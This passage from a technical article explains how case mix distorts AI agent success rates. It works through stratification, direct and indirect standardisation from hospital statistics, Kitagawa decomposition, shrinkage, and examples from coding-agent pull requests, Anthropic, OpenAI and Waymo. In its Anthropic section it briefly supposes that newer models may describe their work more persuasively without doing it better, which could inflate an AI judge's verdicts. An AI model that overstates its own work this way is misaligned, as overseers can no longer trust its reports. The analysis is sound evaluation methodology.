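Whether a change counts as "the same" in every stratum also depends on the scale used to measure it. If an agent's odds of success double everywhere, its success rate rises from 90% to 94.7% on easy cases and from 20% to 33.3% on hard ones. The odds ratio is the same in both strata, but the gain in percentage points is almost three times as large on the hard cases. An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the data can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

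### How many strata

If strata are too broad, a change in the mix of cases within them can still look like an improvement. With the easy and medium groups merged, the agent solves 630 of 800 cases in month 1 (78.8%) and 769 of 920 in month 2 (83.6%). The gain of 4.8 points has an interval of 1.1 to 8.5, so it is significant by the usual test. But it is almost entirely spurious, because the merged group contains a larger share of easy cases in month 2. This is another reason to fix the strata in advance, because someone who could move the boundaries afterwards could produce a significant improvement from these data.

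The same thing can happen within a stratum even when no strata have been merged. Suppose the agent solves 30% of the difficult cases in the hard stratum and 10% of the very difficult ones. If month 1 has 100 of each, the agent solves 40 of 200. If month 2 has 20 difficult and 60 very difficult cases, it solves 12 of 80. These totals match the table, although the agent has not changed.

Finer strata reduce this leftover difficulty, but they soon contain too few cases. If an evaluator splits the 80 hard cases of month 2 into eight types of ten, the agent may well solve none of the cases of some type. The formula above then gives that rate a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent could never solve such a case. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty. For small counts, the evaluator needs a method such as Fisher's exact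 test, which calculates the probability of the observed table directly.

A stratum with no cases in one month adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. If month 2 had contained no hard cases, the pooled ratio would describe only easy and medium cases, and readers could not tell this from the ratio alone.

### Pull requests from five coding agents

Pinna and colleagues made this kind of stratified comparison on their 7,156 pull requests. Raw acceptance rates ranged from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for OpenAI Codex. Because acceptance also depends heavily on the type of task, they compared the agents in pairs within each of nine task types.

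Comparing ten pairs of agents on nine task types gives 90 possible comparisons. Pinna and colleagues dropped any in which one agent had fewer than ten pull requests, which left 64, and used Fisher's exact test for the 17 with the least data. At the usual 5% level, about three of the 64 tests would come out significant even if all five agents were identical. To guard against this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00078.

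Six comparisons were statistically significant. Five were on bug fixes, where Codex, Copilot and Cursor all beat Devin, and Codex and Cursor also beat Copilot. The other was on new features, where Codex beat Devin. The overall gap between Codex and Devin was 16 points, but it varied widely by task type. Codex led by 37 points on bug fixes (83.0% against 45.6%), while Devin was slightly but not significantly ahead on testing tasks.

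The other 58 comparisons do not show that the agents were equal, because the correction requires a difference of about 3.4 standard errors instead of two, and many of the groups compared contain few pull requests. Claude Code has the best rate for documentation, 92.3%, but this comes from only 13 pull requests, 12 of which were accepted. The widest gap in the study is on testing tasks, with 77.8% for Cursor and 33.3% for Claude Code. Pinna and colleagues take this as a sign that agents differ more on complex work. But *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* reports only six testing pull requests from Claude Code in the full dataset, so the 33.3% must be one out of three or two out of six.

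Task type is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Correcting a typo in an error message and repairing a crash that happens once a week both count as "fixes", so Devin's 45.6% could reflect harder bugs from its users. A language model assigned the types, so some of them may be wrong.

Pull requests to the same project are not independent either, since one maintainer may accept nearly everything and another almost nothing. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that their tests ignore this, which can make results look more certain than they are. This matters more for some comparisons than for others. For Cursor against Copilot on bug fixes, the reported effect size and number of pull requests imply a chi-square statistic (the quantity behind the p-value) of around 13, and the corrected threshold for significance is about 11.3. If clustering within projects inflated the variance by a quarter,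 the difference would no longer be significant. For Codex against Devin on bug fixes, the statistic is around 170, so the difference would still be significant if the variance were ten times as large.

Easier work does not seem to explain Devin's rising acceptance rate, since new features made up a growing share of its pull requests. But the fitted trend, a rise of 0.77 percentage points a week, accounts for only 34% of the variation between weeks. It also ends near 80%, whereas Devin's acceptance rate over roughly the last 11 weeks of the data was 68.0%, probably because the weekly series gives quiet and busy weeks equal weight. Pinna and colleagues also fitted the trend to all of Devin's pull requests together. A stratified analysis would test whether acceptance rose among features and among fixes separately.

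### Why two studies of the same data disagree

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* starts from the same 33,596 pull requests but puts Copilot's acceptance rate at 45% instead of 68%. The difference may come from averaging, because the 45% is an unweighted mean of ten task-type rates, in which 15 style changes count as much as 1,993 bug fixes. Weighting the published rates by the published counts gives the share of all submitted pull requests that maintainers merged.

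| Agent | Submitted | Merged, weighted by counts | Plain mean of task types | Kept by Pinna and colleagues | Acceptance among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 83% | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 67% | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 66% | 139 | 71.9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 55% | 2,252 | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 45% | 2,194 | 68.0% |

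The averaging matters for Claude Code, but for Copilot the proper weighting slightly widens the disagreement. The cause must be the filter that Pinna and colleagues applied. It removed, among others, pull requests that were still open or that nobody but the creator had commented on. *A Task-Level Evaluation* divides merged pull requests by all submitted ones and mentions no such filter, so a pull request still waiting for a decision counts as not accepted. Copilot's pull requests began in May 2025 and the data end on 1 August, so many may have been waiting. The totals imply that the filter kept about 70% of Copilot's merged pull requests and only about 25% of the rest. The published counts do not show how much of this difference comes from open pull requests and how much from the other criteria.

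The filter had the opposite effect on Codex, lowering its rate from 83% to 78% and shrinking its lead over Copilot from 40 points to 10. About 98% of Codex's pull requests received no comments, so the filter kept only 9% of them, presumably the ones that someone found reason to discuss.

Stratifying by task type does not protect against this. In the filtered data, Copilot beats Devin on bug fixes, one of the six significant results, but in the unfiltered data their rates are 42% and 43%. Claude Code also loses its lead on new features, falling from 72.6% to 57%, behind both Codex and Cursor. An evaluator might reasonably prefer the filtered figures to measure how often reviewed proposals succeed, but measuring what happens to everything an agent submits requires the unfiltered figures, with open cases counted separately.

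The unfiltered counts also include a real case in which a pooled ratio hides a difference between task types. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for Copilot against Devin, pooled over ten task types, is 0.68, a moderate disadvantage for Copilot. The ratio is 0.96 on bug fixes, where the two are nearly level, but 0.52 on new features, where Copilot's odds of acceptance are about half of Devin's. With thousands of pull requests of each type, chance is unlikely to explain that difference, even allowing for some clustering.

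### Anthropic's hardest internal tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the success rate of Claude Code, the company's own agent, doubled on internal users' most challenging tasks between August and December 2025. Because the result covers only those tasks, an increase in easy requests could not have produced it by itself.

Claude read each session, sorted it into one of four levels of complexity and judged whether the task had succeeded. When a judge sees the finished session, the agent's performance may influence its rating of the task's complexity, a risk the previous section described for transcript ratings. The post also omits the number of sessions, the share of work at each complexity level and the starting success rate, so the doubling could be from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Over the same months, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3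 per session, but this appears to be an average over all sessions, so a shift towards easier tasks could account for some of the drop.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supplies some of the missing information. It also sorts internal sessions into four groups (trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended), with a Claude judge deciding success. The success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months, so it must have been about 26% in November 2025. If the hardest group is the same in both publications, which Anthropic does not state, the earlier doubling was probably from about 13% to about 26%. With 80 sessions in each month, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would run from about 1 to 25 points, though Anthropic presumably used many more sessions.

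Drift in the difficulty labels alone is unlikely to explain the later rise of 50 points. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the success rate on trivial tasks at about 90% by May 2026. If the judge had begun to label trivial tasks "open-ended" and Claude had not improved on genuine open-ended work, more than three quarters of the open-ended group would have to be trivial tasks to lift its rate from 26% to 76%. That is hard to believe, so Claude very likely did improve, although the size of the gain is less certain. Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term. A more lenient judge is harder to rule out, since newer models may describe their work more persuasively without doing it better. Having engineers score a sample of sessions from both periods, without knowing the dates, would help to settle whether the judge became more lenient.

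### Matching 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses much finer strata. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated market value of the average task, based on what freelancers charge, rose by 27%.

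The study examined whether people who understand their subject get better results from the agent. Because experts might bring different tasks, the researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, value band, month, subject and broad occupation group (software or other). Among these matched sessions, apparent novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, and people with intermediate or greater knowledge reached it 28% to 33% of the time. Verified success requires a favourable judgement from Claude plus some hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

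This deals well with differences in the type of work, and hard evidence is better than a verdict alone. The weak point is the measure of expertise, which Claude also inferred from the session, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons may make the user look less expert, which would exaggerate the gap.

The matching does not show whether Claude improved, because it compares sessions within the same month and so removes any change over time. Anthropic says that success rates rose over the seven months, both among software workers and among others. To find out how much of that rise came from better performance, the researchers would need to compare sessions from different months that match on type of work, value, subject and occupation, which they have the data to do.

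When part of a workload moves from one type of task to another, the overall success rate changes by the share that moved multiplied by the gap between the two types' success rates. Bug-fixing's share fell by 14 percentage points. Even if bug-fixing succeeded 20 percentage points less often than the work that replaced it, its decline would raise the overall success rate by only roughly 2.8 points. The shift towards more valuable tasks may have lowered the rate, if those tasks are harder.

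Fine matching can leave some sessions with nothing to compare them to, even in a sample of 400,000. Nine types of work, seven months and two occupation groups make 126 cells, and dividing these by value and subject makes more. A cell that contains only experts or only novices contributes nothing to the estimated gap. The result therefore describes only the kinds of work that both experts and novices bring, which may exclude the most specialised tasks.

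### OpenAI's results by task length

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports rising success rates by task length, though the longer tasks often involved human help. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. The chart leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Excluding points with so little data is sensible, but it probably removes long tasks from early in the year most often, and a reader would need those as the baseline for any gain on hard work.

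The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read the same chart much less favourably. He counted only successes without human help. By this measure, agents succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, and their success rate was 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes. The July results were similar to those for the whole period. His reading is consistent with OpenAI's text, which counts successes with or without intervention, because an agent can finish more tasks while needing as much help as before.

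OpenAI published an update in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If OpenAI kept its minimum of 50 sessions per data point, chance is unlikely to explain either rise. Even with exactly 50 sessions a month, the interval on the 23-point gain would run from about 5 to 41 points.

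Changes in the kinds of task within each length group are a more plausible explanation. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems (the software that runs finished models). Monitoring was among the categories that grew most between January and August, according to the September report.

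If these rates applied within the two-to-four-hour group and stayed constant, about 43% of the group's tasks would have had to change from inference code to monitoring to produce the full 23-point rise. A change that large seems unlikely, so agents probably did get better at tasks of this length. A smaller change in the mix could still account for several points, and a table of success rates and task counts by both length and type would show how many.

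In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written after the update, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He puts the corresponding figure for Google at about nine minutes. OpenAI had changed its method since his earlier estimate of 15 minutes, so the difference between the two estimates does not measure progress.

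His measure can also barely change while agents improve a great deal on long tasks, because it depends on the task length at which success falls to 80%, and agents are far below 80% on anything that takes hours. On short tasks, agents may have little room left to improve. If one in ten of the under-15-minute requests were impossible to fulfil, an agent that completed 86% of all such requests would already be completing about 96% of the possible ones.

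## Standardisation methods from hospital statistics

A hospital's death rate depends on who its patients are as well as on how well it treats them. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, studied very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. In one large unit with full intensive care, 12.5% of the babies died, compared with 8.3% in a smaller unit. These raw rates make the large unit look much worse, but its babies were lighter and more premature. Given the risks each unit's own babies faced, the large unit had 6% more deaths than expected and the smaller one 17% more, though neither excess was statistically significant.

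Health services compare providers to find failing units, to help patients choose, and to pay providers for good results. Several countries, including Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, use the hospital standardised mortality ratio, a risk-adjusted measure that dates from 1999. The two main methods of adjustment are direct standardisation, which applies each provider's own rates to one common case mix, and indirect standardisation, which applies one common set of rates to each provider's own cases.

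### Direct standardisation

The evaluator chooses a standard case mix and calculates the success rate each version would have on it:

Directly standardised rate = Σ wₛ × pₛ

Here wₛ is the share of stratum s in the standard mix, and pₛ is the version's success rate in that stratum. The two-month example has three obvious candidates for the standard mix.

| Standard mix (easy / medium / hard) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
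|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1's mix (50 / 30 / 20) | 67.0% | 66.5% | −0.5 | −4.1 to +3.1 |
| Both months combined (60 / 26 / 14) | 72.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −3.4 to +3.2 |
| Month 2's mix (70 / 22 / 8) | 77.8% | 78.1% | +0.3 | −2.8 to +3.4 |

Standardising removes the 11.1-point rise, whichever mix the evaluator uses. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and its sign depends on the mix. The agent gained one point on easy cases and lost five on hard ones, so month 2 scores higher only if the standard mix has more than five easy cases for every hard one.

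The two mixes measure performance on different workloads, so more data would not settle which sign is right. A company that expects its work to look like month 1 should use the first row, and one that expects month 2 to continue should use the last. The evaluator should choose the mix before seeing the results, because otherwise a vendor whose new version is better only at easy cases could pick a mix that favours it. The choice affects the sign only when the agent improves in some strata and gets worse in others. In the weaker variant of month 2, the agent did worse in every stratum, so it scores below month 1 on any mix.

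Direct standardisation can also magnify chance variation in a small stratum. If month 2 had contained only eight hard cases, one more success would have raised the hard-case rate by 12.5 points. Hard cases make up 20% of month 1's mix, so that success would have added 2.5 points to the overall standardised score.

### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation avoids that problem because it doesn't use the new version's stratum rates. The evaluator takes reference failure rates from a larger or earlier set of results, works out how many failures they would produce on the new version's cases, and compares that number with the failures that occurred:

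O/E = observed failures ÷ Σ (nₛ × rₛ)

Here nₛ is the number of cases in stratum s and rₛ is the reference failure rate in that stratum. Hospital statisticians usually count deaths, so a ratio below 1 is good, as it is when an evaluator counts failures.

With month 1 as the reference, the failure rates are 10%, 40% and 80%. Applying these rates to month 2's cases gives 70 + 88 + 64 = 222 expected failures. The agent failed 219 cases, so its O/E ratio is 0.99. The weaker variant failed 244, so its ratio is 1.10.

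The first result restates the last row of the table above, since 222 failures in 1,000 cases is a success rate of 77.8% and 219 failures is a rate of 78.1%. An O/E ratio always uses the case mix of the version under assessment. It is therefore a useful but narrow measure of whether that version did better on its own cases than the reference would have done.

The calculation needs only the total number of failures and the number of cases in each stratum. If a company published its case mix, an outsider with suitable reference rates could therefore check the company's claim without seeing its success rate on hard cases.

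The reference should not include the results under test. If the evaluator took the failure rates from both months combined, the weaker variant's expected failures would rise from 222 to 232 and its ratio would fall from 1.10 to 1.05. Half of the apparent decline would disappear because the reference would include the worse month's results. In *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) prove more generally that when the reference includes the hospitals under comparison, a hospital's ratio moves towards 1 as the hospital grows, even if its care stays the same. Similarly, a poorly performing agent that handles most of a company's cases would look better than it should if the reference included those cases.

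### Splitting the rise into two parts

Standardisation removes the effect of case mix. A manager may also want to know how large that effect was. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate it in 1955, which divides the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the stratum rates:

Case-mix part = Σ (change in share × average success rate)

Success-rate part = Σ (change in success rate × average share)

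Each average is the midpoint between the two months.

| Stratum | Case-mix part (points) | Success-rate part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.20 × 90.5 = +18.1 | +1 × 0.60 = +0.6 |
| Medium | −0.08 × 60.0 = −4.8 | 0 × 0.26 = 0.0 |
| Hard | −0.12 × 17.5 = −2.1 | −5 × 0.14 = −0.7 |
| Total | +11.2 | −0.1 |

The two totals add up to the rise of 11.1 points. Without the averages, the split between mix and success rates would depend on which was changed first. Changing the mix first attributes +10.8 points to the mix and +0.3 to the success rates. Changing the success rates first attributes −0.5 points to the success rates and +11.6 to the mix. Kitagawa's averages give the midpoint of the two results for each component.

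Having fewer hard cases raised the overall success rate, although the case-mix entry in the hard row seems to show the opposite. Each entry counts only the successes gained or lost in its own stratum and ignores the matching change in the other strata's share of cases. Subtracting the overall average of 72.55% from each stratum's success rate corrects this without changing the total. The decline in hard cases then contributes 6.6 points, more than half of the case-mix effect, while the growth in easy cases contributes 3.6 and the decline in medium cases 1.0.

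The success-rate part can be near zero because a gain in one stratum cancels a loss in another, as happens here. The pooled odds ratio has the same limitation. Any fault in the strata also affects the decomposition. For example, if the hard cases in month 2 were harder than those in month 1, the difference would appear as a change in success rate.

### Why two O/E ratios cannot be compared

An O/E ratio compares one agent with the reference. Ranking several agents by their ratios, as newspapers do with hospitals, can put them in badly wrong order.

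Suppose the reference failure rates are 10% on easy cases and 80% on hard ones. Two identical agents each fail 5% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, but people send them different mixes of easy and hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Observed failures | Expected failures | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 900 | 100 | 45 + 80 = 125 | 90 + 80 = 170 | 0.74 |
| Agent B | 100 | 900 | 5 + 720 = 725 | 10 + 720 = 730 | 0.99 |

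Agent A appears to have 26% fewer failures than expected, and agent B appears average. Both are better than the reference only on easy cases, and agent A has many more easy cases. Direct standardisation gives them the same score on any common case mix.

A better agent can even have the worse ratio. If agent B improved to failure rates of 4% on easy cases and 79% on hard ones, it would beat agent A in both strata, but its ratio would be worse, at 0.98.

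Two ratios are safe to compare if the agents have the same case mix, or if each agent's failure rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates in every stratum. An agent meets the second condition if, for example, it fails 20% less often than the reference on both easy and hard cases. Agents often improve unevenly, so an evaluator can't assume this condition holds. As Roessler and colleagues recount, the statistician George Udny Yule warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation was safe only for comparing single pairs of populations.

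The same problem affects comparisons of one agent over time. Comparing month 2 with month 1 is safe when month 1 supplies the reference rates, because only those two months are being compared. But many companies would find it more natural to plot a monthly O/E ratio using fixed reference rates, such as the failure rates of their human staff. That ratio can change with the case mix even if the agent's success rate in every stratum stays the same.

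### How large the bias is in practice

Evans and colleagues measured this bias using records of 7,243 babies born at 24 to 31 weeks of pregnancy. They fitted a model of death risk to one unit's records, then used it to estimate how many babies would have died in each other unit if every baby had faced the same risk as in the first unit. Units compared this way have identical care by construction, so their ratios should be equal.

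Dividing one unit's ratio by another's gave between 0.92 and 1.00 among the three units that provided the full range of care, and between 0.79 and 1.56 among the eight that provided less intensive care. Between the two types of unit, the result reached 1.68, so one unit's ratio could be up to 68% higher than that of another unit that treated every kind of baby just as well.

That extreme figure is less certain than it looks because it came from applying the death rates of a unit with only 236 babies and 11 deaths, which makes the model very unreliable. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that small samples may have exaggerated the bias. They also found no easy way to predict the bias. Even when two units had closely overlapping shares of babies in six risk bands, five pairs of ratios differed by more than 20%.

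In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) found smaller effects in most of the 61 Dutch hospitals they studied. They kept each hospital's observed and expected death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients, but gave every hospital the average share of urgent patients. The mortality ratios changed by −2.6% to +5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that were significantly better or worse than expected.

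When Pouw and colleagues repeated the exercise with patients' other illnesses instead of urgency, eight hospitals changed group. One hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123 (where 100 is as expected), moving it from 23rd place to 57th. In a comparison over time, another hospital's 2009 ratio dropped from 97 to 79 when that year's mix of illnesses was replaced with the hospital's average mix for 2006 to 2009. They changed only one patient characteristic at a time, so the full bias could be larger.

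AI agents' workloads probably differ more than those of general hospitals in one country, given how much the task mix varied between the coding agents Pinna and colleagues compared. The spread among the neonatal units may therefore indicate the risk for agent comparisons better than the small changes in most Dutch hospitals do.

### Expected rates from a regression

Three strata are enough for an illustration, but hospitals adjust for age, diagnosis, earlier illnesses and many other factors. An agent's cases might also differ in length, type, programming language and the quality of the user's instructions. Dividing cases into five lengths, nine types and four kinds of customer already makes 180 strata, so 1,000 cases would leave fewer than six in each on average.

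Hospital statisticians usually get their expected rates from a logistic regression instead. This model adds up the effect of each characteristic on the log-odds of failure, which is the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. An invented model for an agent might be:

Log-odds of failure = −2.2 + 0.6 × (number of times the human completion time doubles from 5 minutes) + 1.0 if the task uses a web browser

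A 20-minute task is two doublings from 5 minutes, so its log-odds of failure are −1.0, or a 27% chance. If it uses a browser, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. For an 80-minute task, the chances are 55% without a browser and 77% with one. The evaluator calculates this chance for every case the new version attempted and adds up the results to get the expected number of failures.

The model can use completion time in minutes without grouping it, and it can estimate expected rates for combinations that are rare in the reference data. To do this, it assumes that needing a browser changes the log-odds by the same amount for short and long tasks. If long browser tasks are much harder than this assumption implies, an agent that receives many of them will look worse than it is. The evaluator can add an interaction term for the combination, but estimating it requires enough long browser tasks.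 A model with every interaction among grouped characteristics would reproduce the stratum rates and have the same problem of small samples.

Regression doesn't make O/E ratios comparable either. Pouw and colleagues tested whether the effect of an urgent admission on the risk of death differed between hospitals, and found significant differences in 19 of 50 diagnostic groups, where chance alone would produce two or three. Comparisons based on a well-fitted national model can therefore still be unfair to hospitals with different case mixes, because hospitals differ in which kinds of patients they treat best.

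### Empty strata and direct risk standardisation

Direct standardisation gives comparable scores, but it fails when a provider has no cases in some stratum. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give an example with two hospitals, one of which admits no children. That hospital has higher death rates than the other for adults (12% against 10%) and the elderly (24% against 20%). The other hospital's death rate for children is 20%. If the standard mix is a quarter children, half adults and a quarter elderly, the standardised rates are 12% for the hospital without children and 15% for the other. The worse hospital looks better because a quarter of the standard mix contributes no deaths to its score.

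Scaling up its remaining weights so that they add to 1 raises its rate to 16%, only 7% worse than the other hospital's. Comparing both hospitals on adults and the elderly alone shows the real difference of 20%. Two agents can be compared in the same way when one never receives a certain kind of task, as long as the evaluator reports which tasks the comparison leaves out.

When many providers are compared on many characteristics, few strata may contain patients from every provider. Nicholl and colleagues analysed about six million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital lacked patients in some combinations, and the combinations it did have often covered less than 80% of the standard mix.

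They therefore propose to standardise by predicted risk instead of by patient characteristics. A logistic regression on all the hospitals' data estimates each patient's risk of death. The statistician sorts patients into bands by that risk, with about the same number of deaths in each band, and calculates each hospital's death rate within every band. The hospital's score is the average of those rates, weighted by each band's share of all patients. Ten or twenty bands replace thousands of combinations of characteristics, so each hospital has very few bands with no patients.

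The choice of method mattered for some hospitals. Two of the eight with the worst scores under ordinary direct standardisation (with the weights scaled up) were not among the worst 40 under the new method. Using ten bands instead of 25 barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.998). The new scores were also very close to the hospitals' O/E ratios, which suggests that the bias in those ratios was small for general hospitals with similar patients. Nicholl and colleagues caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

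Nicholl and colleagues overstate the method when they say it "always enables fair comparisons", because two kinds of task can have the same predicted risk while an agent fails less often on one of them. Suppose the regression gives browser tasks and coding tasks in one band a 50% risk of failure, and two identical agents both fail 60% of the browser tasks and 40% of the coding tasks. If 90% of the first agent's tasks in the band are browser tasks and 90% of the second's are coding tasks, their failure rates will be 58% and 42%. Risk bands solve the problem of empty strata, but they bring back some of the unfairness of O/E ratios. Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the method of standardisation. A later section covers ways that hospitals found this choice can go wrong, including changes in clinical coding and the constant risk fallacy.

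### Small samples and hierarchical models

If an evaluator ranks many agents by their success rate on hard cases, the agents tested on the fewest hard cases will cluster at the top and bottom of the list. For example, an average agent that solves 20% of hard cases but is tested on only eight has a one in six chance of failing them all, which would put it at the bottom with 0%.

Hierarchical models deal with this by assuming that the agents' true success rates vary around a common average. The model then pulls each agent's observed rate towards that average, and pulls harder when the agent has fewer cases. In its simplest form:

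Adjusted rate = B × own rate + (1 − B) × average rate

B = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between agents, σ² is the variance of a single case's outcome, and n is the agent's number of cases. Suppose the average success rate on hard cases is 20% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and τ² is 0.05² = 0.0025.

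| Hard cases attempted | Solved | Own rate | B | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 17.8% |
| 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.56 | 17.2% |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 0.93 | 10.7% |

The agent that failed all eight of its cases now ranks above the one that solved 12 of 80. This is reasonable if the aim is to minimise error across all the agents, because eight failures are weak evidence. If the assumptions are correct, the adjusted rates will on average be closer to the true rates than the raw ones are.

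However, the adjustment can hide a poor performer that has few cases. An agent whose true success rate is 10%, half the average, would have an adjusted rate of about 18.9% on average with eight hard cases, and 10.7% with 800. A reader who saw 18.9% would have no reason to avoid it. For a buyer choosing an agent for hard work, or a patient choosing a surgeon, missing a poor performer may be worse than a false alarm.

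The objection is strongest when a small number of cases is itself a bad sign. A surgeon who rarely performs an operation may be worse at it for lack of practice. An agent may have few hard cases because users have learned not to send them, and its rate should then not be pulled towards the average of agents that people trust with hard work. The evaluator could instead use the average of other agents with few hard cases, if there are enough such agents, and should publish the raw counts beside the adjusted rates.

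A funnel plot avoids the adjustment by showing each provider's own ratio against its expected number of events, with limits that widen as that number falls. In Pouw and colleagues' plot for 2009, 15 Dutch hospitals were below the limits and seven were above them. A small hospital's bad ratio would still be visible on such a plot, but its position inside the limits would show that chance could explain it.

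### Human drivers as the reference for Waymo's cars

Waymo's researchers have applied indirect standardisation to its driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities and have a far larger workload than most deployed AI systems. They compare the taxis' crashes with those that human drivers would have had in the same places. Chen, Scanlon and three colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, set out the method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024).

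They divided the counties of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa (which contains Phoenix) into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they calculated the human crash rate per mile from police reports and traffic counts. They then averaged the rates in proportion to where Waymo's cars had driven 21.9 million miles without a human driver:

Human benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

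The cells are the strata, human drivers' crash rates are the reference rates, and the benchmark is the expected rate. The San Francisco benchmark was 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, 38% above the county average of 5.86, because Waymo's cars spent more of their time in dangerous areas. The benchmark was 14% above the county average in Phoenix and 21% above it in Los Angeles.

Time of day mattered less. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove 40.5% of their miles between 6.30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for all traffic in 2016. Adjusting for this alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together, because the traffic counts for each cell did not record the hour.

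These adjustments make human drivers look worse and the cars look better, so it matters that Waymo's own staff devised them. But the same method at first made Waymo's cars look worse. Their first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the benchmark was below the county average. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how the benchmark rose to more than 30% above that average as the service spread. Without the adjustment, the comparison would have overstated the cars' safety early on and understated it later. That paper also comes from Waymo, and it calls for outside researchers to have access to the data.

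Waymo now publishes its mileage by cell and a list of its crashes, so others can repeat the calculation. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a location-adjusted benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 observed crashes against about 1,023 expected, an O/E ratio of 0.18.

The adjustment for location does not produce this gap. If San Francisco's 2024 multiplier for injury crashes (also 1.38) still applied, removing it would change the reduction in that city from 90% to 86%. The correction for unreported human crashes matters more. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and without that correction the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Traffic or road layout may also differ within cells, but the differences would have to be enormous to account for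 this gap. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) rightly notes that dividing crashes by miles is not enough, because the result also depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on the cars' operating conditions.

Waymo's researchers have since extended the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) adds human benchmarks for freeways. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) uses a new source of traffic data to build benchmarks by hour and day of the week. The published figures through June 2026 do not yet adjust for the hour, so they probably understate the risk human drivers would have faced.

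Waymo's results for individual cities show why O/E ratios need care. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the benchmarks, which are 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The cars' own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, so the larger reduction in San Francisco doesn't necessarily mean that the cars drive much better there.

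The overall reduction therefore depends on where the cars drive. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes. If half of the San Francisco miles had been driven in Phoenix instead, with every city's rates unchanged, the overall reduction would have been about 79% instead of 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. The increase from 80% to 82% is not evidence that the cars have improved, because a change in the mix of cities could produce a larger difference. To find out whether they have, Waymo would have to compare its earlier and later cars on the same mix of places.

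## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

The methods so far need a difficulty label for every case before the comparison starts. With item response theory (IRT), an evaluator instead uses a record of which agents solved which tasks to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. Psychologists developed the theory for examinations, where candidates may sit different papers but still need comparable marks.

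### The Rasch model

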